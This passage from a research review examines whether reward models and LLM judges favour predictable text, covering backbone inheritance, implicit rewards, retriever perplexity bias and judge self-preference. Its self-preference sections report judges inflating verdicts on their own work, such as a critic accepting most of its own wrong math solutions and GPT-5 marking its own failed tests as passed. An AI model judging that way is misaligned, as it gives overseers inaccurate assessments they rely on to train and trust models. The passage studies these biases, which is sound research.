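Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested more directly whether preference training passes on a bias towards predictable text. They followed two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through imitation training and then DPO. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Both families' stories became more predictable to an outside model, but nearly all of the change came with imitation training. After that stage, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token than the base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. After DPO, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%.

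When judging which story was better, no trained model favoured the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point more than its base model did, with length held constant. The study covered only ten writing prompts, so its estimates are uncertain, but the upper bounds on the increase were at most about 7 points per unit of mean log-probability. The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points per unit between closely matched answers. This comparison is rough, because a model's stated probabilities need not behave like human choices, and a model may learn a preference that affects its writing but not its judgments. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs would give a more direct answer.

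## What a reward model keeps from its backbone

Part of any link between reward and likelihood may come from human raters, who seem to favour predictable wording (typicality bias). The pretrained network, or backbone, could add a bias of its own. To separate the two effects, researchers train reward models on different backbones with the same preference data. Any systematic differences between the scores must then come from the backbones.

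For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy. On new pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size were about equally accurate (71.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The answer a reward model picked also scored higher with reward models from the same pretraining run than with those from other runs, and this gap did not disappear at larger sizes.

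Preference data therefore leave much of a reward model's behaviour undetermined, and pretraining determines part of the rest. The effect of pretraining need not involve likelihood. Networks pretrained on the same collection of text should assign similar likelihoods to the same answers, so disagreements between reward models built on them probably have other causes. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares many base models trained on one small preference dataset and reports large differences in performance, but accuracy alone does not show what kind of answer each one favours.

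### Words for agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes in more detail what carries over from the backbone to the reward model. The researchers tested ten leading public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing ever, in slightly different phrasings, and the other half asked for the worst.

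The words came from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad dimensions of human values. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". For each reward model and prompt, the researchers ranked the words by score and took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

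When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. When it asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The effects were medium-sized, with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation) between 0.40 and 0.43. The preference is relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families. Those ten tokens included on average 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based ones.

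The reversal matters for the likelihood trap because a preference for generic text would depend on how common the text is in general, not on how well it fits the prompt. If Gemma-based models gave communion words high scores only because these words are generally likely under Gemma, they would also do so when asked for the worst thing. They give them low scores instead, so the inherited preference seems to be for words that fit the prompt.

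A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. Whether the prompt asked for something good or bad, Llama-based models ranked words for authority higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words for loyalty and sanctity lower. These differences could reflect the probability each backbone assigns to the words, but they could also have other causes.

### The same split in the backbones' probabilities

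The researchers next recorded the log-probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the nouns after the same prompts. The split between agency and communion appeared again, including the reversal for negative prompts. It was present in the chat versions and in the versions that had only been pretrained (p < 0.001 for both), so it predates any training on human preferences.

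A fixed word list can only reveal differences that someone thought to look for. To search the whole vocabulary, the researchers needed a score for how much two models differ on each token. An obvious candidate is the log-ratio $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. This has the same form as an implicit reward. But it ranks junk tokens highly, because two tiny probabilities can differ by a huge factor even when neither model would ever write the token. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

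$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

These invented numbers show the effect:

| | Junk token | "Freedom" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's probability, $p$ | 0.000000000001 | 0.05 |
| Llama's probability, $q$ | 0.000000001 | 0.50 |
| Plain log-ratio | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Mixture-weighted log-ratio | 0.0000000035 | 0.63 |

To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. On new prompts in the training format, the mixture-weighted log-ratio ranked all ten words at the top of the vocabulary. Three of the seven alternative measures did equally well, but only one of them still matched it when the format changed. Between those two, the researchers preferred the mixture-weighted log-ratio because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

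They then applied it to the question about the greatest thing ever, using Llama 3.2 3B and the smallest Gemma 2 model. Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" leaned most towards Llama, and "Love" leaned second most towards Gemma, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

A token scores zero on this measure if both models give it the same probability, however high that probability is. The measure therefore cannot detect a preference for generic wording that all language models share, and neither can the style measure that Fein and colleagues used.

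### How much preference training removes

Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their backbones, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and four more pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback.

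With the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints and levelled off about a third of the way through training, but never closed. Both models moved towards the middle, as the Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The choice of collection made little difference to the final gap, but the number of comparisons mattered. About 100,000 or more seemed necessary to offset the difference between Gemma and Llama.

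A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other models did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it persisted after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models from another group still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method keeps the language modelling head and adds a loss term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. The extra term may also preserve the preferences inherited from the backbone, but confirming this would require training on the same data with and without it.

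The exact amount of data needed is uncertain. The training runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the backbone's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This may preserve more of the backbone than full training does. The checkpoint results also come from a single question and fixed random seeds.

There is strong evidence that a reward model's relative preferences among words follow its backbone, but this does not establish that reward models score longer answers by their likelihood. The researchers compared groups of words between model families, and differences between families can match the backbones' probabilities even if reward does not track likelihood from one answer to the next. Related experiments searched for high-scoring answers and found similar themes, but only in answers of up to nine tokens. For full-length answers, the closest evidence points the other way,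 since Fein and colleagues found that none of their reward models correlated most strongly with the style of its own backbone.

Changing the backbone reveals only the preferences on which backbones differ. Large language models are trained on similar text and probably treat much of the same wording as generic. If every reward model inherited a preference for generic wording, the comparison would show no difference between them.

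### Two heads on one network

A reward model could plausibly inherit associations from its backbone because the reward head and the language modelling head use the same kind of hidden state. A language model computes the probability of "love" as an answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, while a reward model computes its score from the hidden state after "love". The same network produces both states, so an association learned in pretraining, such as one between "love" and "the greatest thing", can raise both the word's probability and its reward. The two scores then have a common cause, and the reward need not depend on the probability itself.

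Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how a reward model generalises when the backbone is frozen and only the head learns. Suppose one training step uses a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$. The reward of any other answer $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ then changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar{x}, \bar{y})^{\top}\big[h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\big],$$

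where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the reward model had given to the wrong choice. An answer gains reward if its hidden state is closer in direction to that of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one. The labels determine which answers to move towards, but the backbone determines which answers are similar.

Suppose a labeller prefers a warm reply to a curt one. With one backbone, the product of hidden states in the formula might be 0.8 for "love" and 0.3 for "freedom". With another, it might be 0.3 for "love" and 0.8 for "freedom". The same label then raises the reward for "love" more in the first reward model and the reward for "freedom" more in the second, although no labeller compared the two words.

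The formula also clarifies what a preference for likely text would require. Suppose that some direction $p$ in the hidden state encodes how predictable an answer was. Adding up all training steps gives the head's final weight on that direction:

$$p^{\top}w_{\text{end}} = p^{\top}w_{\text{start}} + \eta \sum_i g_i\; p^{\top}\big[h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i})\big].$$

The starting weights are random, so they don't systematically favour predictable or unpredictable answers. The weight becomes clearly positive only if preferred answers lie further along the direction than rejected ones. This can happen because labellers like predictable wording, or because the backbone's representation of predictability overlaps with that of something else they like, such as clarity. With a frozen backbone, pretraining can supply the feature, but the labels determine whether it raises or lowers the reward.

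Most developers train the backbone too, usually briefly and with a low learning rate. Research on text search offers some evidence that such training changes hidden states only modestly. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) took networks fine-tuned for search and reattached their original word-prediction layers. The combined networks still predicted missing words fairly well, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had thoroughly rearranged the hidden states. These were small networks of an older type, so the result may not hold for current reward models.

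### Why a score from token probabilities generalises worse

Razin and colleagues also compared ordinary reward models, which compute the score with a head on the hidden state, with implicit reward models, which compute it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same preference data and loss, so they differed only in how they computed the score.

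In a simple test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The team wrote four answers that expressed agreement, which counted as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. Ordinary reward models and implicit rewards both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the ordinary reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

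The reason is easiest to see with one-word answers and frozen hidden states. If "Yes" is preferred to "No", the implicit reward's loss depends only on the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The normalising constant that makes probabilities sum to 1 cancels, so training changes only the output weights for these two tokens. The implicit rewards for "Sure" and "Never" started equal and stay equal, giving 50% accuracy on that pair. A reward head can rank them correctly if the hidden state after "Sure" resembles the one after "Yes".

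The implicit reward can do worse than chance on longer answers. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of alternatives that would fit in the same place. A paraphrase of a preferred answer often uses those alternatives, so its reward can fall.

Results on realistic data were more mixed. The table shows average accuracy across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

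| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar solutions | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

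The reward head did better when the wording changed, but the implicit reward did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave this exception to future work.

They also rule out a popular explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, that these models have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In one experiment, the models judged whether a route through a network visited every point exactly once and returned to the start. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new examples, although the underlying language model could not produce any correct routes. Tests without the reference model showed that subtracting its log-probability does not explain the gap either.

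These results are evidence against a strong form of the third premise, that reward models prefer likely text for the same reason likelihood-based metrics do. Even after identical training, a score computed from token probabilities generalises differently from one computed by a reward head. However, accuracy on paraphrases doesn't measure how reward varies with likelihood, so a reward head could handle paraphrases well and still give the more predictable of two good answers a higher score.

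### A similar claim about text search

Many search systems use a retriever, a network that turns a query and a passage into vectors and uses their product as a relevance score. Like a reward model, a retriever starts as a pretrained language model and learns to score from labelled examples. Several retrievers rank passages rewritten by a language model above human originals with the same content. Wang and colleagues attribute this to perplexity. They argue that rewritten passages are more predictable and that retrievers give predictable text higher scores.

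A simple correlation could mislead, since a passage's content affects both its perplexity and its relevance. The team therefore used two-stage least squares, a method for estimating causal effects. It relies on an instrument, a variable that changes perplexity but has no other effect on the score. Here the instrument was whether a person or Llama 2 had written the passage. The first stage estimates how much rewriting changes perplexity, and the second relates that predicted change to the relevance score. With only two kinds of writer, the estimate reduces to a ratio:

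$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\text{mean score (rewritten)} - \text{mean score (human)}}{\text{mean perplexity (rewritten)} - \text{mean perplexity (human)}}.$$

If rewriting lowers perplexity by 2 and raises the score by 1, the estimate is −0.5. For six retrievers on three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, and 10 of these were statistically significant. But the method assigns the whole effect of rewriting to perplexity. Rewriting can also change length, vocabulary and clarity, and if any of these affects the score directly, the estimate is wrong.

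Wang and colleagues support the estimate with a mathematical argument. Let $L_{\text{LM}}$ be the loss for predicting masked words, $L_{\text{ret}}$ the retrieval loss, and $d$ the vectors for a passage's tokens. Under certain conditions,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ret}}}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_{\text{LM}}}{\partial d},$$

where every entry of $K$ is positive and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. To a first approximation, a change that makes each token easier to predict then also makes the passage seem more relevant.

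The proof assumes that the average vectors of the query and the passage point in the same direction, that the rows of the output layer's weight matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, and that, after fine-tuning, the network is an exact inverse of its word-prediction layer. It also replaces the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities with a simpler one.

Little of this argument carries over to reward models. It requires a network that averages over all positions, whereas a reward model uses only the last. A reward model also has no separate query vector that the answer has to match. Its head learns a direction from the labels, and if labellers preferred surprising answers, the reward could fall as answers became more predictable. Wang and colleagues leave networks that predict the next token to future work.

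Later studies also cast doubt on the explanation for retrievers. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of labelled search results. Their index is positive when a retriever favours human text and negative when it favours machine text. After training, the index for a retriever called Contriever fell from 19.9 to −25.5 on scientific claims and from 17.7 to −22.6 on general questions. If the preference for machine text came from pretraining alone, it should have been there before the labelled training.

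Xion and Nejdl then reattached a word-prediction head to each retriever to measure perplexity with the retriever's own network. Between a human passage and its rewritten version, the retrievers gave the one with lower perplexity the higher relevance score only about half the time. For Contriever on scientific claims, the rate was 42.2%, below chance.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, trace the preference to the relevance labels. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, so a retriever can learn to use predictability as a shortcut. However, perplexity was only very weakly correlated with relevance score. Over about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation was between −0.02 and −0.03 for five retrievers, or at most about 0.1% of the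 variation in scores.

Huang and colleagues also changed the training data. In one version, the irrelevant examples were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so both sides of each comparison had similar wording. With this data, the average preference for machine text was −0.023 on their index, compared with −0.097 under standard training. The retrievers became less accurate at search, so wording may not be the only reason for the change.

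Preference datasets have a similar imbalance, in that base models tend to assign higher likelihood to the preferred answers. The labels could therefore teach a reward model to favour likely text, and this preference could look inherited from the backbone. To test this, researchers could train one reward model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs selected so that the preferred answer is more likely in exactly half of them, with similar likelihood margins in both directions. If the second model still gave more likely answers higher scores at equal quality, the backbone would be the more plausible source of the preference. Unlike a comparison between backbones, this test could detect a preference that all the backbones share.

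## Evidence from language models used as judges

Instead of training a reward model, an evaluator can ask a language model which of two answers is better. Such a judge uses its original language modelling head rather than a scoring head, so the same network can give both a verdict on an answer and the answer's likelihood. This makes the two easy to compare. Most such comparisons find that judges favour likely text to some degree. It is less clear whether they favour it because it is likely, since predictable answers are often better too.

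### How a verdict differs from a likelihood

To get a verdict, the evaluator writes a prompt that contains a question and two answers, A and B, and asks which is better. The evaluator then looks up the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. The score for answer A is

$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(\text{A} \mid \text{context})}{p(\text{A} \mid \text{context}) + p(\text{B} \mid \text{context})}.$$

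If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.2, answer A scores 0.75. Many judges favour the answer in one position, either first or second, so evaluators usually ask again with the order swapped and average the two scores. When the judge gives ratings instead, the evaluator can multiply each possible rating by its probability and add up the results.

The evaluator gets an answer's likelihood by giving the model only the question and looking up the probability of each token in the answer, as GPTScore does. The verdict comes from a token after both answers, and its formula doesn't include the answer's own probability. A judge can therefore rate a looping answer as worse even though it assigns every repeated word a high probability. The verdict and the likelihood can still be related, because the network processes both answers before it gives a verdict, and its hidden states may encode how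 surprising they were.

### The early evidence

The first studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B rate two kinds of text that humans had also rated: sentences that put structured data into words, and corrections of grammatical errors. The researchers rescaled the human and model ratings to the same mean and range, then subtracted the human rating from the model's rating for each text. Their likelihood bias score is the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. It is positive if the model overrates likely text and underrates unlikely text.

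The score in effect compares two correlations. Let $L$ be the log-probability, $J$ the judge's rating and $H$ the human rating. If both sets of ratings have the same spread, then for ordinary correlations

$$\rho(L,\, J - H) = \frac{\rho_{LJ} - \rho_{LH}}{\sqrt{2(1 - \rho_{JH})}}.$$

On the data descriptions, GPT-3.5 had a bias score of 0.38, and its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.48. By this formula, the correlation with likelihood was about 0.39 higher for GPT-3.5's ratings than for the human ratings. The same calculation gives a difference of about 0.19 for Llama 2.

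The bias was stronger for qualities that depend on the source data. GPT-3.5's bias score was 0.43 for relevance and 0.40 for coverage of the data, but 0.26 for fluency. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood biases the judge less when it is closely related to the quality being judged. Length may also contribute, because they used total log-probability, which tends to be higher for short texts. A sentence that omits facts is shorter than a complete one, and a judge that overlooks omissions will overrate it. This produces a positive bias score for coverage even if the judge has no preference for likely wording.

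The researchers then tried to correct the bias through the prompt. They included the eight examples where likelihood and the judge's error were most extreme in the same direction, along with the human ratings. The original prompt, used for comparison, contained eight random examples.

| Task and judge | Bias score, random examples | Bias score, biased examples | Correlation with humans, random examples | Correlation with humans, biased examples |
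|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data descriptions, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data descriptions, Llama 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar corrections, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar corrections, Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

None of the changes on grammar corrections was significant at the 5% level. But Llama 2's bias on data descriptions nearly disappeared even though the weights were the same with both prompts, which suggests that the weights alone do not fix the link between verdict and likelihood.

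Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate 1,600 news summaries, which experts had also rated. They grouped the summaries by rating and computed the average perplexity of each group under a GPT-3 model. They did the same for the articles behind the summaries. The table shows the results for coherence:

| Rating | Summaries, by GPT-4's rating | Summaries, by experts' rating | Articles, by GPT-4's rating | Articles, by experts' rating |
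|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The summaries that GPT-4 rated highest were much more predictable than those it rated lowest, while the difference was small for the experts' ratings. But GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, and these summaries are probably more predictable themselves because they reuse the articles' wording. Part of the trend may therefore come from differences between articles. Comparing summaries of the same article would be more informative.

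Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a user chose between two models' answers. They calculated each answer's perplexity under the judge and sorted the pairs by the difference. They then plotted how often the judge and the human voters each chose answer A at each level of difference.

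Five of the six open models in the main test chose the lower-perplexity answer more often as the perplexity gap between the two answers grew, and in four of them this trend was clearly stronger than in humans. The trend was also stronger than in humans for the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that the team added later. At a given perplexity gap, most judges' preferences looked the same whether or not they had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own text because it is predictable to them.

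However, a steeper curve than the human one is only weak evidence of bias, because noise in individual votes flattens the human curve. If better answers tend to be more predictable, a judge that recognised quality more consistently than a single voter would also have a steeper curve. Noise in human ratings can inflate the likelihood bias score in the same way.

### Critics of mathematical solutions

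Mathematics allows a stricter test because a solution's final answer is either right or wrong. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by Qwen2-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They kept sets of three solutions, one from each model, that gave the same final answer to the same problem. Half the sets had the right answer. Each model then judged all 1,890 solutions.

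The critics were usually more lenient with their own solutions. Qwen2 accepted 72.4% of its own wrong solutions and rejected 6.3% of its own correct ones. When it judged Mistral's solutions to the same problems, with the same final answers, Qwen2 accepted 33.3% of the wrong ones and rejected 30.8% of the correct ones. The exception was Mistral, which accepted about 90% of wrong solutions whichever model wrote them.

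Tian and colleagues next divided the solutions into ten groups by their perplexity under the critic. All three critics tended to accept low-perplexity solutions too readily and became stricter as perplexity rose (p < 0.05 for each). The groups mixed different problems, so problem difficulty may explain part of the trend. Errors can also be easier or harder to spot in solutions that reach the same wrong answer.

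To counteract the preference, the team changed how much each verdict counts in reinforcement learning. If a critic calls a solution correct, the weight is the solution's perplexity divided by the average perplexity of the solutions the critic called correct. If it calls a solution wrong, the weight is the inverted fraction. A "correct" verdict on a solution with 1.5 times the average perplexity therefore gets a weight of 1.5. This strengthens the training signal for verdicts that go against the critic's usual preference. The method also averages the loss separately over correct and wrong solutions.

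The table compares it with standard reinforcement learning. Imbalance is the gap, in percentage points, between the share of wrong solutions a critic accepts and the share of correct solutions it rejects.

| Critic | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, perplexity-aware | Imbalance, untrained | Imbalance, standard training | Imbalance, perplexity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
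| Qwen2-7B | 64.7% | 74.8% | 79.8% | 34.4 | 35.2 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 75.6% | 77.9% | 21.7 | 36.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.4% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 84.7 | 32.7 | 24.7 |

For Qwen2, the perplexity weights alone raised accuracy from 74.8% to 78.5% and reduced the imbalance from 35.2 to 24.1 points. Weighting against low perplexity should have made the critic worse if low perplexity were a reliable sign of correctness, so the gain is better evidence of a real bias than the trend across perplexity groups is.

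### How much of self-preference likelihood explains

Much of the interest in this subject comes from self-preference, the tendency of judges to overrate their own text, which likelihood-based metrics share. In the Chatbot Arena study, GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with voters in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer. The study could not test whether perplexity explained this bias because GPT-4's perplexities were not available.

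Recent studies suggest that likelihood explains part of self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimated how much more often judges support answers from their own model family, with other features of the answers held constant. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, when the regression also included the answer's likelihood under the judge. Both likelihood and family remained significant. The paper cautions that a common cause, such as quality, could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated, so the drop does not isolate likelihood's effect.

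Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that check an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion is a test that a program either passes or fails. The researchers measured how often a judge marked failed criteria as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 marked as passed 38.0% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' programs, a ratio of about 20.

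If judges overrated their own answers only because these were predictable, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers of similar perplexity. The team checked this for nine open-weight judges by sorting all answers into four equal groups by perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Only the LiveCodeBench ratio is well above 1, and predictability may still explain some of that, because the group is broad and the judge's own answers may be the most predictable within it. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable estimate.

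Whether a judge recognised its own work made a clearer difference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Pombal and colleagues do not test whether judges favour the more predictable of other models' answers. Their results therefore limit how much of self-preference likelihood can explain, but do not rule out a preference for likely text.

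Roytburg and colleagues showed that some apparent self-preference also comes from judges that can't solve the problem. When they replaced a judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, 89.6% of the measured self-preference remained on average, so 10.4% depended on who had written the answer. Larger models often showed more of the self-preference that depended on authorship. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave its own wrong answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 23.3 points more probability than the replacements.

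This leaves less self-preference that likelihood could explain. But the test did not measure perplexity, and a replacement from a similar model may be almost as predictable to the judge as its own answer. If so, a general preference for likely text would raise both scores and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

Judges also tend to favour English answers, which could be another effect of predictability. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer in different languages, and told them to ignore the language. For M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained as a multilingual judge, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge tended to favour the more predictable answer, but perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in its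 preferences.

Adding the language to the regression improved its predictions, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge still favoured an English answer more strongly if the alternative was in Chinese. The measurement may understate the role of perplexity, because GPT-4.1 rewrote each answer in the judge's own style before the researchers computed its perplexity, and the rewriting could have added noise.

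### Judges followed through training

Most of these studies test finished models, so they don't show whether a preference for likely text appeared in pretraining or later. Nik Khah and Bahreini addressed this question in a story-writing experiment that followed the OLMo-2 and Zephyr models from their base versions through each stage of training, including a final stage of reinforcement learning for OLMo-2.

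The researchers measured a story's surprise as its average negative log-probability per token, given the writing prompt. Without the prompt, the opening words of any story look improbable, which makes short texts seem less predictable than they are. One story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 per token, about three times the average for stories by base models.

Before measuring any preference, the researchers checked that each judge could tell a story from a copy with its words in random order. All of them passed when the question was which story was better, choosing the intact one in 88% to 100% of pairs. Each judge then compared pairs of real stories by the other family, and the researchers fitted

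$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log n_x - \log n_y),$$

where $p_x$ is the judge's probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is surprise and $n$ is length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held constant.

| Judge | $b$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2, trained on examples | −0.048 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
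| OLMo-2, trained on preferences | −0.064 | −0.16 to 0.03 |
| OLMo-2, final | −0.069 | −0.18 to 0.03 |
| Zephyr, base | 0.024 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Zephyr, trained on examples | 0.023 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Zephyr, trained on preferences | 0.076 | −0.03 to 0.20 |

For OLMo-2's judges, the two stories in a pair differed in surprise by 0.40 on average. With the base model's slope, that difference gives the more predictable story an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points. Training changed this very little. In Zephyr's estimates, the less predictable story has the advantage.

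Training changed the models' judging far less than their writing, which became 7% to 25% less surprising to an outside model. With only ten prompts, the true shift in judging could be larger than the measured one, so the researchers calculated a one-sided 95% upper bound on how far training could have moved each judge towards the more predictable story. For an average pair of stories, the largest bound was 2.7 points, enough to double OLMo-2's initial preference. For pairs at the 90th percentile of difference in surprise, the bounds were 4.9 points for OLMo-2 and 4.3 for Zephyr. At the 95th percentile, they were 5.5 and 5.2.

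The direction of each judge's preference is less certain than the lack of change. Every pair contained stories from two different training stages, and the later-stage stories were more predictable. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some of OLMo-2's slopes changed from negative to positive. The data therefore can't show whether these judges favour predictable or unpredictable writing.

Other biases changed more during training. Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled. When judging creativity, OLMo-2's judges also became more sensitive to the order of the two stories. Every trained judge failed the scrambled-text check on creativity, and one Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A metric based on likelihood would almost never choose scrambled text, since random word order makes a text very improbable.

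Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, using one Zephyr model as the writer. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its writing less predictable. Sampling at a higher temperature did, but when the researchers read a sample without knowing which story was which, they gave the higher-temperature stories lower marks for coherence. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but two of the four less predictable stories they read had serious breaks in logic. Across both sets, they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. They never gave these pairs to a judge, because a judge that preferred the more predictable story might have been right.

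### From prompted judges to reward models

A judge's preferences can pass directly to a reward model through the labels used to train it. For example, GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, where the preferred answer is the more likely one in nearly 60% of pairs. If some of the excess over 50% comes from a bias in GPT-4, a reward model trained on the data can learn that bias, regardless of which language model it is built on.

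Judges and reward models also share at least one bias without any such transfer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of several kinds of automated judge, notes that both favour longer answers.

But a prompted verdict depends on how the model interprets the question, which is why a few examples or a change from "better" to "creative" can alter it so much, whereas a reward model learns its scores from training labels. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) show how much prompted verdicts can differ from judgements learned from labels. They tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better superficially. The verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, but classifiers trained on the judges' internal states with human labels did better.

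A trained head may therefore avoid a bias that appears in the same network's verdicts, but it can also pick up a new one. The classifiers outperformed the verdicts most in tasks where surface features alone predicted the human label, so some of the gain may come from learning those features. A reward model could learn to favour predictable wording in the same way, even if the judge did not favour it.

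Judges and reward models have shown opposite preferences between languages. When the question was in English, most prompted judges tended to prefer English answers to answers in other languages. The four reward models that scored the same answers in 23 languages tended to give higher rewards in less familiar languages. The tasks differed, since the judges saw two answers side by side and the reward models scored each answer alone. Even so, a judge's preference for familiar text is weak evidence that a reward model will share it.

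## Do reward models reward repetition and vagueness?

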